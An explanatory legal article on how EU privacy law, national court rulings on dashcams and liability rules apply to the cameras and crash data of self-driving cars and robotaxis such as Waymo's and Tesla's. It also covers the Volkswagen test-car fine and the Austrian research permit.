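# Privacy and liability for self-driving cars: camera recording, crash data and who is at fault

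## What self-driving cars record and the legal ideas involved

A self-driving car uses a computer to drive for at least part of a journey. The computer relies on cameras and other sensors pointing in every direction, so the car films pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers and front gardens wherever it goes. Few of the people filmed have agreed to it. When the car hits somebody, this footage is often the best evidence of what happened.

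Two bodies of law apply to that footage. Privacy law limits what the car may record and what a company may then do with the footage. In the European Union, this mainly means the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Liability law decides who pays for an injury. The two can conflict because a privacy regulator will usually want footage of passers-by deleted quickly, while an injured cyclist may need all of it a year later. A liability claim depends first on who or what was driving, and a privacy complaint on whether the recording concerns an identifiable person.

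### Driver assistance and automated driving

The usual yardstick for the first of these is SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Most of the legal argument concerns levels 2, 3 and 4. Following the definitions in Simmons & Simmons' *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's guide to the EU rules:

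- At level 2 the system steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver must supervise it continuously and stays fully responsible.
- At level 3 the system does all of the driving under certain conditions and watches the road itself, but a person must be ready to take over when it asks.
- At level 4 the system does all of the driving within set limits, such as one mapped area, and nobody has to step in even if it fails.

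Level 2 is driver assistance. At level 3 and above, the car has an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that do all the driving, at least in some conditions, without a person watching the road. A robotaxi is a taxi driven by such a system with nobody at the wheel.

Levels 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. Simmons & Simmons remark that level 3 still requires human supervision, which contradicts their own definition. A level 3 user has to stay available, which is a much lighter duty than watching the road. Product names add to the confusion. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is driver assistance, because a driver must supervise it.

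Two details of the SAE standard are important after a crash. First, the level of automation depends on the feature in use, so the same car can be at level 3 on one stretch of road and at level 2, or have almost no automation, a few minutes later. Crash recorders are therefore needed to establish what was switched on at the moment of impact. Second, a person's role depends on the design of the system, regardless of what the person actually does. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control and "still has the role of driver". The same is true of someone who falls asleep while using driver assistance.

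This distinction matters legally because the law developed around human drivers, and liability rules in the EU still largely assume one, according to Simmons & Simmons. Under driver assistance, a court can judge whether the driver was paying attention. With an automated driving system, that person was allowed to look away or was never in the car, so the injured party has to seek compensation from the company behind the system, the vehicle's keeper (the person or company that runs it on its own account, usually the owner) or an insurer. The SAE levels are not themselves law, though, and each country has its own rule on who counts as the driver.

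### The sensors on two current cars

Waymo, a robotaxi company in the same group as Google, has a larger set of sensors than Tesla. Waymo (2024) listed 13 cameras, 4 lidar units and 6 radar units on its sixth-generation system. In February Waymo (2026) announced driverless operation with that system on a vehicle named the Ojai, at first for employees and their guests. Tesla's *Cameras*, a page of the manual for the privately owned Model Y, lists nine cameras: one above the grille, one above the rear number plate, two in the door pillars, two at the top of the windscreen, two on the front wings and one in the cabin. Waymo (2026), in a privacy policy it updated in August, and Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice* give more information about sound and location.

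| | Waymo robotaxi, sixth generation | Tesla Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Outside cameras | 13 | 8 |
| Cabin cameras | record video during trips | 1, off until someone enables a feature that needs it |
| Lidar | 4 | none listed |
| Radar | 6 | none listed |
| Microphones | outside: an array for sirens; inside: audio recording only in support calls or when a rider enables it | sound detection, after the car has requested permission |
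| Location | pick-up, drop-off and route of each trip | by default stays in the car or leaves it without a link to the owner; a crash or emergency braking lifts that protection |

Cameras that can pick out traffic-light colours and road signs also pick up faces and number plates. Lidar sends out laser beams and uses the reflections to build a three-dimensional "point cloud", in which a pedestrian appears as a shape. Radar tracks the distance, speed and size of objects, even in snow and darkness. The outside microphones often let the system tell where a siren is coming from before the emergency vehicle is in view. Waymo says it has safeguards to limit how much human speech the microphones collect.

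The figure of 29 cameras that also circulates for Waymo refers to its previous generation, on the Jaguar I-Pace, according to 9to5Google's *Waymo’s 6th-generation hardware has a ‘significantly reduced cost’*. The drop from 29 to 13 does little for privacy, because the new cameras have 17 megapixels each, and Waymo says it needs fewer of them because of that resolution.

Besides pictures and sound, a modern car records data about its own behaviour. According to the *Disclaimers* page of Tesla's manual, electronic modules in the Model Y record braking, acceleration, speed, direction, location and the vehicle identification number, a unique code that the manufacturer gives each vehicle. The car periodically sends vehicle information to Tesla. Tesla also states on that page that it does not record or store GPS data for a particular vehicle, except for the location of a crash. These two passages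 seem hard to reconcile. Most likely, the car tracks its location but Tesla keeps no history of it, though the wording gives little assurance to an owner who needs to prove a journey.

### When sensor data are personal data

The GDPR applies only to personal data, which it defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company. Whether someone is "identifiable" can be hard to decide. The Court of Justice of the EU considers all the means that the holder of the data, or anyone else, is reasonably likely to use to identify the person. A person can be identifiable even if no single party holds all the information needed to identify them.

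The Court of Justice of the EU applied this test to vehicle identification numbers on 9 November 2023. A German association of independent parts dealers wanted repair information from the truck maker Scania, including these numbers, and a court in Cologne asked whether EU law obliged manufacturers to provide them. To answer, the Court had to decide whether the numbers are personal data. It held that such a number is not personal data on its own, but "becomes personal as regards someone who reasonably has means" of connecting it with a particular person. A vehicle's registration certificate lists the number with the holder's name and address, so the number is personal data for anyone who has it and can reasonably get that information. If the vehicle belongs to a company, the number may not be personal data at all.

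Under the ruling, if the dealers who receive the numbers can link them to people, the numbers are personal data for the dealers and, indirectly, for the manufacturer that makes them available, even if the manufacturer could not have made the link itself. A company therefore can't avoid the GDPR just by passing data to someone who can identify the people involved.

In September 2025 the Court returned to the subject in a case about pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a name. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*, whether such data are personal depends on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person.

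This relative approach may not change much in practice. The law firm Taylor Wessing wrote in 2024 that the car industry and many regulators, including the German data protection authorities, still treated the vehicle identification number as personal data in itself. The difference often has no practical effect for a manufacturer, because it can usually identify the owner from its sales and service records.

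The definition of personal data has also been under negotiation. The European Commission has proposed a "Digital Omnibus" that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. On 21 October, the member states settled their position for talks with the European Parliament, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the existing definition. Until the member states and Parliament agree on a text, that definition and the Court's reading of it apply.

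A sharp picture of a face is clearly personal data, since a neighbour or an employer could recognise the person. Waymo accepts that its street recordings may include faces and number plates. Waymo's *Cameras inside the car* states that the company's systems are not designed to identify individuals with this data. That is relevant to how intrusive the filming is, but it doesn't take the pictures outside the GDPR, because the test for personal data also covers what other people could reasonably do with them. Anyone who can get information from the vehicle register can link a number plate to a person, much as they can with a vehicle identification number.

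It is less clear whether lidar data is personal. A point cloud doesn't show a cyclist's face in recognizable detail, and an outline with no time or place attached would be hard to connect with anyone. But lidar outlines are rarely recorded without other information. Waymo uses its short-range lidar to attach accurate distances to camera images, so the outline comes with a photograph of the same cyclist at the same moment. As long as the company keeps the two together, it would be difficult to argue that only the photograph is personal.

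Time and place can be enough to find someone in a car's footage. Waymo has a form for people in Britain who think one of its cars has filmed them, which requires a precise location, date and time. Those who ask for access receive a blurred video of about 30 seconds.

Even technical data can describe a person. *Autonomous Driving And Data Privacy* (Baeriswyl, 2026), a lawyer's account of the Swiss rules, gives the example of brake pads that wear out unusually fast, which may indicate an aggressive driver. The car's identification number links this data to the keeper, but the driving style may be that of a daughter or an employee who borrowed the car, so personal data can be attributed to the wrong person.

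### Four stages in the life of a camera frame

Much depends on who holds the data, so it matters where a picture goes. One example is a single frame in which a Model Y's front camera records a cyclist.

In live use, software in the car detects the cyclist and the car reacts. Tesla says that, by default, the images for its driving features never leave the vehicle. How far privacy law applies at this stage is debatable. Taylor Wessing argues that the GDPR applies only to a limited extent to processing inside the car if neither the manufacturer nor any third party can access the data, although the manufacturer must still design the system with privacy in mind and explain it to users. That reasoning suits a private car but fits a robotaxi poorly, because the company that runs the service also controls the vehicle and any data stored in it.

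The frame may next go into a short buffer. With the dashcam function on, the Model Y records in a loop to a USB drive and overwrites old footage unless someone saves it. Tesla's *USB Drive Requirements for Recording Videos* says the loop holds up to 60 minutes. Once the car has stored a recording of a stranger, the legal question is how long it may be kept. Constant overwriting is one of the safeguards Taylor Wessing recommend. In Sentry Mode, which guards the parked car, the car records no more than 10 minutes at a time, a limit Tesla attributes to EU privacy requirements.

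According to Tesla's *Dashcam*, the car can save a clip from the buffer after a collision or airbag deployment, when someone touches the screen, or, if the owner has chosen that setting, when the driver presses the horn. Touching the screen or pressing the horn saves the last ten minutes. Each clip consists of six videos, one per camera view, so honking at a cyclist can save an hour of footage, most of it showing uninvolved people. Whoever keeps this footage for a purpose needs a good enough reason to do so. For a private car, that is primarily the owner, and Tesla tells owners that they are solely responsible for complying with local camera rules. Under the GDPR, the question is who the controller is, meaning the person or company that decides why and how to process personal data and is responsible for it.

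The saved clip is also a starting point for evidence, but it has some weaknesses. On playback it shows the car's speed, steering angle and the state of the self-driving systems, but Tesla cautions that these values can differ slightly from those in the car's other records. Tesla also warns owners not to rely on the automatic trigger to record every serious event.

The last stage is upload, and Tesla describes two ways it happens. After a serious event such as a collision, the car automatically sends a clip of up to 30 seconds with the vehicle identification number, and possibly the time and place. The car also sends clips of up to 30 seconds for training the driving software, but only if the owner has consented. Tesla calls these training clips anonymous, meaning that they are not linked to the owner or the vehicle. But the consent comes from the owner, and a clip that isn't linked to the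 owner can still show the cyclist's face. Tesla says that it removes personal data from shared reports or applies "privacy preserving techniques", which the notice does not specify.

Waymo doesn't ask passers-by for consent. To make maps and to test and improve its vehicles in Europe, it relies on legitimate interest, a GDPR ground that doesn't require consent but doesn't apply if the rights of the people recorded outweigh the company's interest. Waymo sets no fixed period for deleting recordings.

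Upload is legally distinct because the purpose of the image changes. The car took the picture to avoid hitting a cyclist, and a company now wants it for something else. Baeriswyl gives the hypothetical example of a software supplier that receives crash images of a red light. If the supplier only extracts error codes for the fleet operator, it is acting on the operator's behalf. Once it uses the images to improve its recognition software in general, it is pursuing its own purpose and becomes a controller, with a controller's duties towards everyone in the picture.

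### Four ways of assigning a loss

After a crash, four legal ideas do most of the work.

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care, as when a driver reads a message, misses a red light and hits a pedestrian. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. For example, if a tyre bursts without warning and the car injures someone on the pavement, the car's keeper has to pay even though nobody did anything wrong. Under product liability, a manufacturer or supplier is liable for harm caused by a defective product, as when a fault in the braking software sends a car into the van ahead. Comparative fault divides a loss among everyone who contributed to it, including the victim. If a speeding driver hits a cyclist who is riding at night without lights, the cyclist's compensation is reduced to reflect the cyclist's share of the fault.

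These ideas can apply to the same crash, but they require different evidence from the recordings. For a negligence claim against a driver, the victim needs to show what the driver could see and what the driver did. A product liability claim often requires proof of what the system detected and how it responded, which the manufacturer has but the victim does not. A strict liability claim requires the least evidence, sometimes little more than proof that the vehicle caused the injury. Comparative fault also considers the victim's own conduct, so the footage an injured cyclist requests may well reduce the award.

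### An invented crash for comparison

In a hypothetical crash, a vehicle hits a cyclist, who suffers a loss of 1,000,000 in the local currency (euros in Germany, pounds in Britain, dollars in the United States). The cyclist is 20% to blame. In version A, the vehicle is a robotaxi, which is 80% to blame. In version B, it is a private car using driver assistance, and the driver is 60% to blame and the manufacturer 20%.

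| | Cyclist | Driver | Robotaxi or manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A: robotaxi | 20% = 200,000 | none | robotaxi: 80% = 800,000 |
| Version B: driver assistance | 20% = 200,000 | 60% = 600,000 | manufacturer: 20% = 200,000 |

In both versions, dividing liability by blame alone leaves the cyclist with a claim to 800,000. But a legal system may cap the amount, make the keeper or an insurer pay first, or let the cyclist collect the whole 800,000 from the driver in version B and leave the driver to recover 200,000 from the manufacturer. "The robotaxi" in version A is shorthand, since a machine cannot owe money. The debtor might be the company that operates the service, the one that developed the driving system or the keeper of the vehicle, and these need not be the same company.

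## Deciding whether a car may film the street in Europe

The GDPR has no special rule for cameras on cars. Whoever runs one has to pass the same general test as a shopkeeper with a camera over the door, and has to pass it separately for each use of the pictures. The test comes down to five questions:

1. Who decides why and how the camera records? That person or company is the controller.
2. Is the recording a purely personal or household activity? If so, the GDPR does not apply and the test ends here.
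3. Which legal ground could cover the recording? For street filming the realistic candidates are consent and legitimate interest.
4. Is the recording necessary for its purpose, or would something less intrusive do?
5. Do the interests of the people filmed outweigh the interest in filming them?

A controller that passes still has to give notice, assess risks and delete footage, which the next section covers.

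### The controller and the household exemption

Rak-Kozerska and Leitner's *How to use dashboard cameras in a compliant way* names the driver as the usual data controller for a private dashcam and the operating company as the controller for a fleet. A dashcam can have more than one controller. If an insurer offers a policyholder a dashcam to reduce fraudulent claims, the Irish data protection authority treats both the insurer and the policyholder as controllers.

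Tesla changed Sentry Mode, which films through the car's built-in cameras, after the Dutch data protection authority raised it with the company in 2023. According to OneTrust DataGuidance's *Europe*, a survey of lawyers in Ireland, Germany, the Netherlands and Italy, the authority still regards the owner as the controller. The owner is therefore responsible for a camera whose position and resolution Tesla chose. The controller is easier to identify with a robotaxi, because the company running the service decides what the car records and why.

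Many private drivers assume that filming from their own car is a household matter, a question the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) answered in a case about a home camera, *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014). Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, fixed a camera under his eaves after unknown people had attacked his family and broken his windows. It filmed his front door, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite, and recorded over old footage when the disk was full. One night in October 2007, someone shot at a window with a catapult. Ryneš gave the police the recording, which helped to identify two suspects. One of them asked the Czech data protection office whether the camera was legal. The office found that Ryneš had filmed people without their consent, had not informed them and had not reported the system.

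The CJEU held that the household exemption did not protect the camera's owner. The exemption covers only "purely" personal activity, and a camera that covers "even partially, a public space" points outwards from the private sphere. The judges were applying the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR, but the GDPR exemption has the same wording. They noted that the law could take account of the owner's interest in protecting his family and property. A camera outside the exemption can therefore still be legal, but its owner needs a legal ground for using it.

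Some German lawyers argued that the ruling concerned only fixed cameras, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected that argument in 2018 and applied the ruling to a dashcam. The Dutch position is looser. The Dutch contributor to the OneTrust DataGuidance survey infers from the authority's guidance that people who record only for their own viewing are probably still exempt, and that the GDPR applies once they publish the film to an unlimited audience. This is hard to reconcile with the Czech case, in which Ryneš had published nothing. Rak-Kozerska and Leitner first say that drivers who film for themselves are exempt, then conclude from the same ruling that only inward-facing cameras can be exempt. Their later conclusion fits the judgment better. Only a human being can claim the exemption, so a robotaxi company cannot.

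### Why passers-by cannot consent

Filming the street can't depend on pedestrians' consent in practice. A moving car records people before anyone could ask them, and it can't switch off its cameras for anyone who would refuse.

In January 2020, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, ruled on a research institute's application to film traffic. In *2020-0.013.649* (2020), it accepted that asking for consent was partly impossible and would at best take disproportionate effort, because the institute could identify and contact people only after filming them. The institute had also objected that asking strangers for consent would require finding out who they were, which its research did not need and which would have made the filming more intrusive.

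A car's owner can't consent on behalf of a cyclist, so the only remaining legal basis for filming is legitimate interest, which may be the controller's own or a third party's. Securing evidence of an accident counts as a legitimate interest almost everywhere in Europe, so disputes about dashcams are usually about whether the filming is necessary and whether that interest outweighs the interests and rights of the people filmed. The GDPR gives particular weight to those of children. A controller who fails either test has no other legal basis for filming.

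### Germany: unlawful film, usable evidence

On 11 September 2014 two cars turned left side by side in Magdeburg and scraped each other. Each driver accused the other of leaving his lane. A passenger could not say exactly where the cars had been, and an expert considered both accounts technically possible. The local court therefore awarded the claimant half of his loss of 2,740.44 euros, which came to a further 293.60 euros after deducting what the other driver's insurer had already paid. The claimant had a dashcam film of the collision, but both the local court and the regional court refused to consider it.

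In *VI ZR 233/17* (2018), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) considered separately whether a driver had been allowed to film and whether a court could use the footage.

The driver had not been allowed to make the recording. His camera regularly recorded for about four hours without any particular cause, and the 40 seconds he offered in evidence came from a longer recording. The judges relied mainly on the fact that filming the whole journey was unnecessary, since a camera can store a short clip when a sensor registers a collision or hard braking. In their view, the balance of interests can favour the dashcam user only if the camera has safeguards such as short recordings triggered by an event, pixelated people and automatic deletion that the user cannot prevent. They did not decide which combination would be enough.

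The film was nevertheless admissible. German civil procedure does not automatically exclude unlawfully obtained evidence, so the judges weighed the interests again, this time only between the two drivers. The other driver had gone onto a public road, where anyone could watch him drive. Crashes happen fast, witnesses remember them badly or take sides, and experts often lack reliable facts to start from. The film could also have helped the defendant. The judges considered that data protection law should protect pedestrians who happened to be in the picture by means of fines and orders, rather than by a civil court refusing to look at the film. They sent the case back so that the regional court could watch the film.

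German courts still have to strike this balance in each case. The judges distinguished secret recordings of conversations, which interfere more seriously with a person's rights. A driver can win a civil claim with dashcam footage and still be fined because of it. The Thuringian data protection authority, TLfDI (2018), welcomed the judgment and warned that dashcam users who come to its attention must expect proceedings.

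The court applied the law in force before the GDPR, but the OneTrust DataGuidance survey expects its main findings to carry over, because the judges had already balanced interests in the way the GDPR requires. In a 2019 position paper, the DSK, the joint conference of the German authorities, considered the interference serious and did not accept the wish to have evidence ready for a possible accident as a justification. In practice, according to the survey, the authorities have not penalised recordings that start 30 seconds to a minute before a triggering event and end at most a minute after it. They accept an unusual movement, emergency braking or a press of a button as the trigger.

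Some people still believe that the court legalised dashcams. The LfD Niedersachsen's *FAQ Dashcams im Straßenverkehr* (2024) addresses this belief, along with the difference between recording with and without a cause.

### Austria: strict, but no blanket ban

The claim that Austria bans all dashcams is a rumour, according to an article on Mondaq. Austrian courts and the country's data protection authority have rejected particular cameras because of how each one worked.

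In the first important case, a driver applied in February 2014 to register a system with one camera facing forwards and one backwards. It held encrypted pictures for 60 seconds and then overwrote them. After a strong shock, or when someone pressed an "SOS button", it saved a readable clip of no more than 90 seconds. The authority refused. The Federal Administrative Court, the first court to hear the case, agreed, reasoning that private people may generally monitor only places over which they have some control, which excludes the street. This reasoning would have made even the most privacy-friendly dashcam illegal.

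Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) also ruled against the driver in *Ro 2015/04/0011* (2016), but according to Mondaq, its objection was narrower. A driver could record for any length of time by pressing the button repeatedly, which the court considered a disproportionate intrusion on other road users.

The authority kept to this position after the GDPR took effect. In July 2018 it rejected a camera that saved only the last 60 seconds, because this camera too could keep a recording permanently at the press of a button. In September it fined the owner of a different camera, which stored everything it filmed whenever the car was moving. The authority found that other road users need not expect such filming, especially when there has been no accident. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker lists a fine of 300 euros dated 27 September 2018, while Mondaq gives 220 euros for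 what appears to be the same decision.

A later case shows that an Austrian driver can get into trouble by reporting someone else. On 29 November 2018, a man in Vienna recorded an accident and removed the memory card from his dashcam to keep the camera from overwriting the footage. He gave the police two printed stills with his complaint against another person. The police reported him to the data protection authority, which fined him 500 euros. The Federal Administrative Court cancelled the fine. It considered only the recording of the accident itself and found a substantial interest in documenting the accident.

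The Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) set that decision aside in *Ro 2020/04/0008* (2022) because the accusation had covered the operation of the whole camera system. The lower court should have found out how the system worked, including how much it saved, and then assessed its operation. The Supreme Administrative Court did not decide whether continuous recording can be lawful under the GDPR.

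Since then the practice seems to have become a little more generous. *Videoüberwachung in Taxifahrzeugen* (2026), guidance for taxi firms from Austria's Economic Chamber (WKO) dated 5 February, states that dashcams are unlawful as a rule but permissible in justified exceptional cases. It reports that the Federal Administrative Court has accepted an event-triggered clip of three minutes and the data protection authority one of five minutes. It also mentions an unnamed case in which pulling out the memory card was acceptable, which sounds like the Vienna case after its return to the lower court. But if saving footage depends on a deliberate act, the Chamber advises firms to assume, if in doubt, that the camera is unlawful. The Chamber represents businesses and does not enforce the GDPR, so its guidance is a useful account of the practice but not an official ruling.

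Under the authority's published criteria, as Mondaq reports them, the camera should similarly serve only to document accidents, point downwards, have the lowest workable resolution and overwrite its recordings continuously. The authority called these criteria a preliminary opinion that the courts might not share, and added that most cameras on the market would not meet them. The Austrian Data Protection Act, in the version on JUSLINE, likewise has no general ban on private filming in public places. Among other grounds, it permits such filming where legitimate interests prevail in the individual case and the recording is proportionate.

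These criteria can be hard for a modern car to meet. The ten-minute clip that a Tesla driver can save by honking is longer than any clip the Chamber reports as accepted, and the driver triggers it by hand. Recording it would probably be unlawful in Austria. In Germany, its length would be more of a problem than the manual trigger.

### Other European countries

Other countries differ mostly in emphasis, as the comparison below shows. The entries for Ireland, the Netherlands and Italy come from the lawyers' survey.

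| Country | Constant recording that the user keeps | Short recording of an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | unlawful without a cause | tolerated from up to a minute before the trigger to a minute after it; a button may trigger it |
| Austria | unlawful | clips of three and five minutes accepted in individual cases; a button is usually fatal |
| Liechtenstein | unlawful without a cause | possible for incidents relevant to legal claims |
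| Ireland | no specific ban; the authority reads the household exemption narrowly | users may keep accident footage for an investigation |
| Netherlands | no specific statute; private viewing probably exempt, publication not | for a parked car, legitimate interest may cover filming that security requires |
| Italy | no specific statute; the lawyers advise against it | acceptable if limited in view and duration |

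Liechtenstein is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. Its data protection authority, Datenschutzstelle Liechtenstein, considers securing evidence of an accident a legitimate interest, but not one that extends to filming traffic when nothing happens. The same reasoning is behind most of the table.

The Austrian decisions don't settle whether Luxembourg, Portugal or Switzerland also bans dashcams, though travellers often hear that all three do. Each country has its own data protection authority and courts, and Switzerland has its own data protection law outside the GDPR.

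Filming from a parked car is harder to justify, because a driver in traffic can point to the risk of a collision, while a parked car may film the same pavement all night. *Dashcam und Datenschutz*, by the Landesbeauftragte für den Datenschutz Sachsen-Anhalt, notes that a parked car could carry a proper sign, which is hardly possible on a moving one, but considers that the filming itself is not permitted. The Italian contributors to the survey also rule out recording the surroundings of a parked, switched-off car. The Dutch contributors are more open to it if security really requires the filming and the owner does not keep the footage too long.

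### Cars that need cameras to drive

All these decisions concern cameras that a driver added to record evidence. A car could drive without them, which made it easy for the courts to demand a milder alternative. An automated driving system has to see the street to avoid hitting people, so switching off its cameras isn't a milder alternative.

The Baden-Württemberg data protection authority (LfDI) has considered both dashcams and automated driving systems. In *Der dauerhafte Einsatz von Dashcams bleibt rechtswidrig* (2017), it insisted that using dashcams continuously and without cause remained unlawful, and cited a Munich court that had fined a woman for running two of them. A few years later, its staff inspected an automated driving system at Mercedes-Benz that used lidar, radar, ultrasound and wetness sensors as well as cameras. They reached a much more favourable conclusion, according to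 *GDPR guidance for automated driving systems provided in Germany*, an account of the authority's annual report for 2022 by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The Mercedes differed in that it converted its pictures into metadata, in effect a description of the objects around the car. The inspectors found nothing in this metadata that would identify a person. The cockpit display showed the driver only what was relevant for driving. The authority doubted that a system processes personal data at all if it converts its pictures at once and deletes the originals with no technical means of getting them back. And even if the GDPR applied, the interest in processing the data would outweigh the minor intrusion.

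The fallback argument is the safer one. The GDPR's definition of processing includes collecting and recording, so the law may cover a picture of a face even if it exists for only a fraction of a second. The Federal Court of Justice did find in 2018 that a device does not interfere with a person's rights if it captures data only incidentally and then deletes them at once, anonymously and without a trace. But that was a point of German constitutional law, and the court decided that the dashcam in the case did not qualify. The talks on the Digital Omnibus could also change the definition of personal data. The Datenschutzbehörde's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026) lists a new definition among the far-reaching changes to the GDPR that the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025.

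The Mercedes assessment applies only to systems that delete the pictures. It does not cover a dashcam function that keeps an hour of video on a USB drive, a clip that the car uploads after a crash, or street recordings like those Waymo makes to improve its vehicles. It may not cover a live feed either. The WKO reminds taxi firms that sending pictures to a control centre counts as processing even if nobody stores them. A robotaxi company whose office staff can look through the car's cameras would therefore need a legal ground to do so.

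The authority warned that its assessment would probably be different for cars that sense their surroundings only visually if the manufacturer used more cameras to make up for missing sensors, particularly to save money. Pinsent Masons do not name a manufacturer, but the description comes close to Tesla's camera-based Model Y. This is an argument about necessity under the GDPR, since the cheaper camera is not the least intrusive means if lidar could detect a pedestrian without photographing a face. The argument has some force, but cars need cameras to read traffic lights and road signs anyway, and Waymo, which uses all three sensor types, has more outside cameras than Tesla. What a car stores seems a better measure of intrusion than the number of cameras it has.

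### Filming to develop the software

The Austrian research institute's project would not have worked if it had deleted the pictures immediately. Its staff drove ordinary cars around Austria, filmed from the driver's viewpoint and picked out stills, including difficult ones with wet roads, darkness or a low sun. People then marked every object in each still by colour. Researchers can use these marked pictures, known as "ground truth", to test whether an algorithm recognises a cyclist as reliably as a human does. The institute refused to blur the faces because an algorithm that had seen only people with blurred faces might fail to recognise real people.

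The Datenschutzbehörde granted the permit on 21 January 2020, for road and rail vehicles, subject to these conditions:

- The vehicles must show who is filming and where people can find more information.
- The institute must protect access to the pictures, for instance with a password.
- Only trained, reliable staff who know their duty of confidentiality may view and analyse them.
- The institute may publish pictures only in anonymised form.
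- It may pass identifiable pictures only to scientific institutions working on safe automated driving, only for research in that field, and only where the interests of recognisable people do not outweigh the research interest. Recipients in countries without adequate data protection must also sign standard contractual clauses.

The conditions set no date for deleting the pictures, and the institute had stressed that it wanted to use its reference material for a long time. An Austrian researcher therefore has far more freedom to keep footage than an Austrian dashcam owner. But the permit depended on a special rule for research in the Austrian Data Protection Act, which requires a public interest, a professionally qualified applicant and proof that consent is unworkable. A company that films streets to improve its own commercial product can't assume that the same rule covers it.

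The permit also covered only the authority's own country. The institute had asked to film in every EU country, because road signs, landscapes and the number of cyclists differ. The authority rejected this part of the application because the GDPR lets each member state make its own rules for research, and other states had presumably done so. A developer testing across Europe may therefore have to satisfy several national laws, even though the GDPR applies throughout the EU.

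The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, could reduce these differences, but its draft guidelines on connected vehicles (Guidelines 1/2020) expressly excluded filming in public spaces, as Zanfir-Fortuna and Colbert (2020) point out in *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Connected Cars Focus on Data Protection by Design*. The draft concentrated on drivers, passengers and owners. It recommended processing data inside the car where possible and, with few exceptions, required the user's consent before a company reads data stored there. A company that retrieves a street video from a private car may therefore need both the owner's consent to access it and a legitimate interest that is not overridden by the interests of the people filmed.

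The Board's general Guidelines 3/2019 on video devices do cover dashcams. According to the Italian lawyers in the OneTrust DataGuidance survey, the Board accepts collecting evidence of accidents as a legitimate interest but does not want dashcams to constantly record traffic or people near the road. That advice suits a windscreen camera but doesn't address how much sensor data a robotaxi company may keep.

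### The argument over constant recording

The best argument for constant recording is that nobody knows in advance when a crash will happen. A camera that starts at impact misses the seconds that show who was at fault. An automatic trigger can also fail, because a light collision with a cyclist may hardly shake a heavy car. If the robotaxi in the invented crash overwrites its film because no sensor reacted, the cyclist with the 1,000,000 loss no longer has the best evidence, and there is no driver to question. Constant recording would also capture the rare situations from which developers learn most.

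But almost all of the footage shows people to whom nothing happened. The Bundesgerichtshof pointed out that such recordings show when and where someone was, how they were travelling, with whom and in what condition. It feared that footage from many dashcams could be combined into profiles of people's movements, particularly with facial recognition. Someone would have to collect private dashcam footage from thousands of owners, whereas a robotaxi fleet can send all of its footage to one company. The Austrian institute conceded that its filming would affect an unlimited number of road users, possibly including children, and might reveal embarrassing behaviour, such as crossing the road illegally. People on the street can't opt out, and most would not know that a passing car was storing their picture.

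Much of this disagreement goes away once "recording" is separated into a buffer and an archive. A buffer that runs constantly and overwrites itself after a few minutes preserves the moments before a crash, which is the footage needed as evidence. Sensitive triggers for saving that footage would deal with most of the remaining risk of losing it, and a robotaxi company could add a quick way for an injured person to have it saved. None of this requires an archive of uneventful journeys. Developers do need pictures of ordinary streets, but that need justifies keeping a selection of useful scenes under restrictions like those in the Austrian permit. It is a much weaker reason to keep everything in case it proves useful.

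## Giving notice and limiting storage when cars film in Europe

A company with a legal ground for filming the street still has to inform the people it films, assess the risks, bind its contractors by contract and document its safeguards. It also has to restrict access to the footage and eventually delete it. Volkswagen was fined 1.1 million euros for neglecting several of these duties on test drives that were otherwise lawful.

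### The Volkswagen test car near Salzburg

In 2019 Austrian police stopped a Volkswagen test car near Salzburg for a traffic check after noticing unusual attachments, which turned out to be cameras. Another company was running the drives for Volkswagen to test and train a driver assistance system meant to prevent accidents. The cameras recorded the traffic around the car, partly so that engineers could analyse errors.

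The data protection authority of Lower Saxony, the German state where Volkswagen has its headquarters, took up the case. It announced the fine on 26 July 2022 in LfD Niedersachsen's *1,1 Millionen Euro Bußgeld gegen Volkswagen* (2022) and listed four breaches:

| Duty under the GDPR | What the authority found |
|---|---|
| Inform the people filmed (Article 13) | The car lacked its magnetic signs with a camera symbol and the required information, because of an oversight |
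| Sign a contract with anyone who processes data on the company's behalf (Article 28) | Volkswagen had no such contract with the company that carried out the drives |
| Assess the risks before high-risk processing starts (Article 35) | Volkswagen had not carried out an impact assessment |
| Keep a record of processing (Article 30) | The record did not explain the technical and organisational safeguards |

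The authority rated all four breaches low in severity. Volkswagen cooperated, corrected the faults immediately and accepted the fine. None of the breaches concerned cars sold to customers.

Barbara Thiel, who headed the authority, did not object to the drives or to the collection and further use of personal data during them. The authority gave particular weight to the system's purpose of preventing accidents. Because the drives had crossed a border, it also involved other European authorities before issuing the fine.

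Lawyers drew different lessons from the case. Orrick's *EU Enforcement Update* (2022) stressed that even minor breaches can lead to a substantial fine. In Osborne Clarke's *Volkswagen fined EUR 1.1 million in Germany for test car's GDPR breaches* (2022), Marc Störing, a partner there, considered the decision positive for the testing of driver assistance. Both views seem right. A regulator had accepted that a carmaker may film strangers to develop its products, which is worth far more to the industry than the 1.1 million euros Volkswagen was fined. But the missing signs were the only breach visible from the roadside, and the authority found the other three once it started checking.

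### Assessing the risks and binding the contractors

An impact assessment for street filming can change where and how often a car drives. In September 2023 the German authorities published a joint position paper on development drives, which they had discussed closely with the car industry's association. LfD Niedersachsen's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2023*, the annual report of the Lower Saxony authority, summarises it. The paper requires an impact assessment and names places that need special protection, such as schoolyards, playgrounds and rooms that a camera can see into from the street. Filming such a place repeatedly makes the intrusion considerably worse. The report also mentions that a test car's microphones can pick up a conversation between two cyclists.

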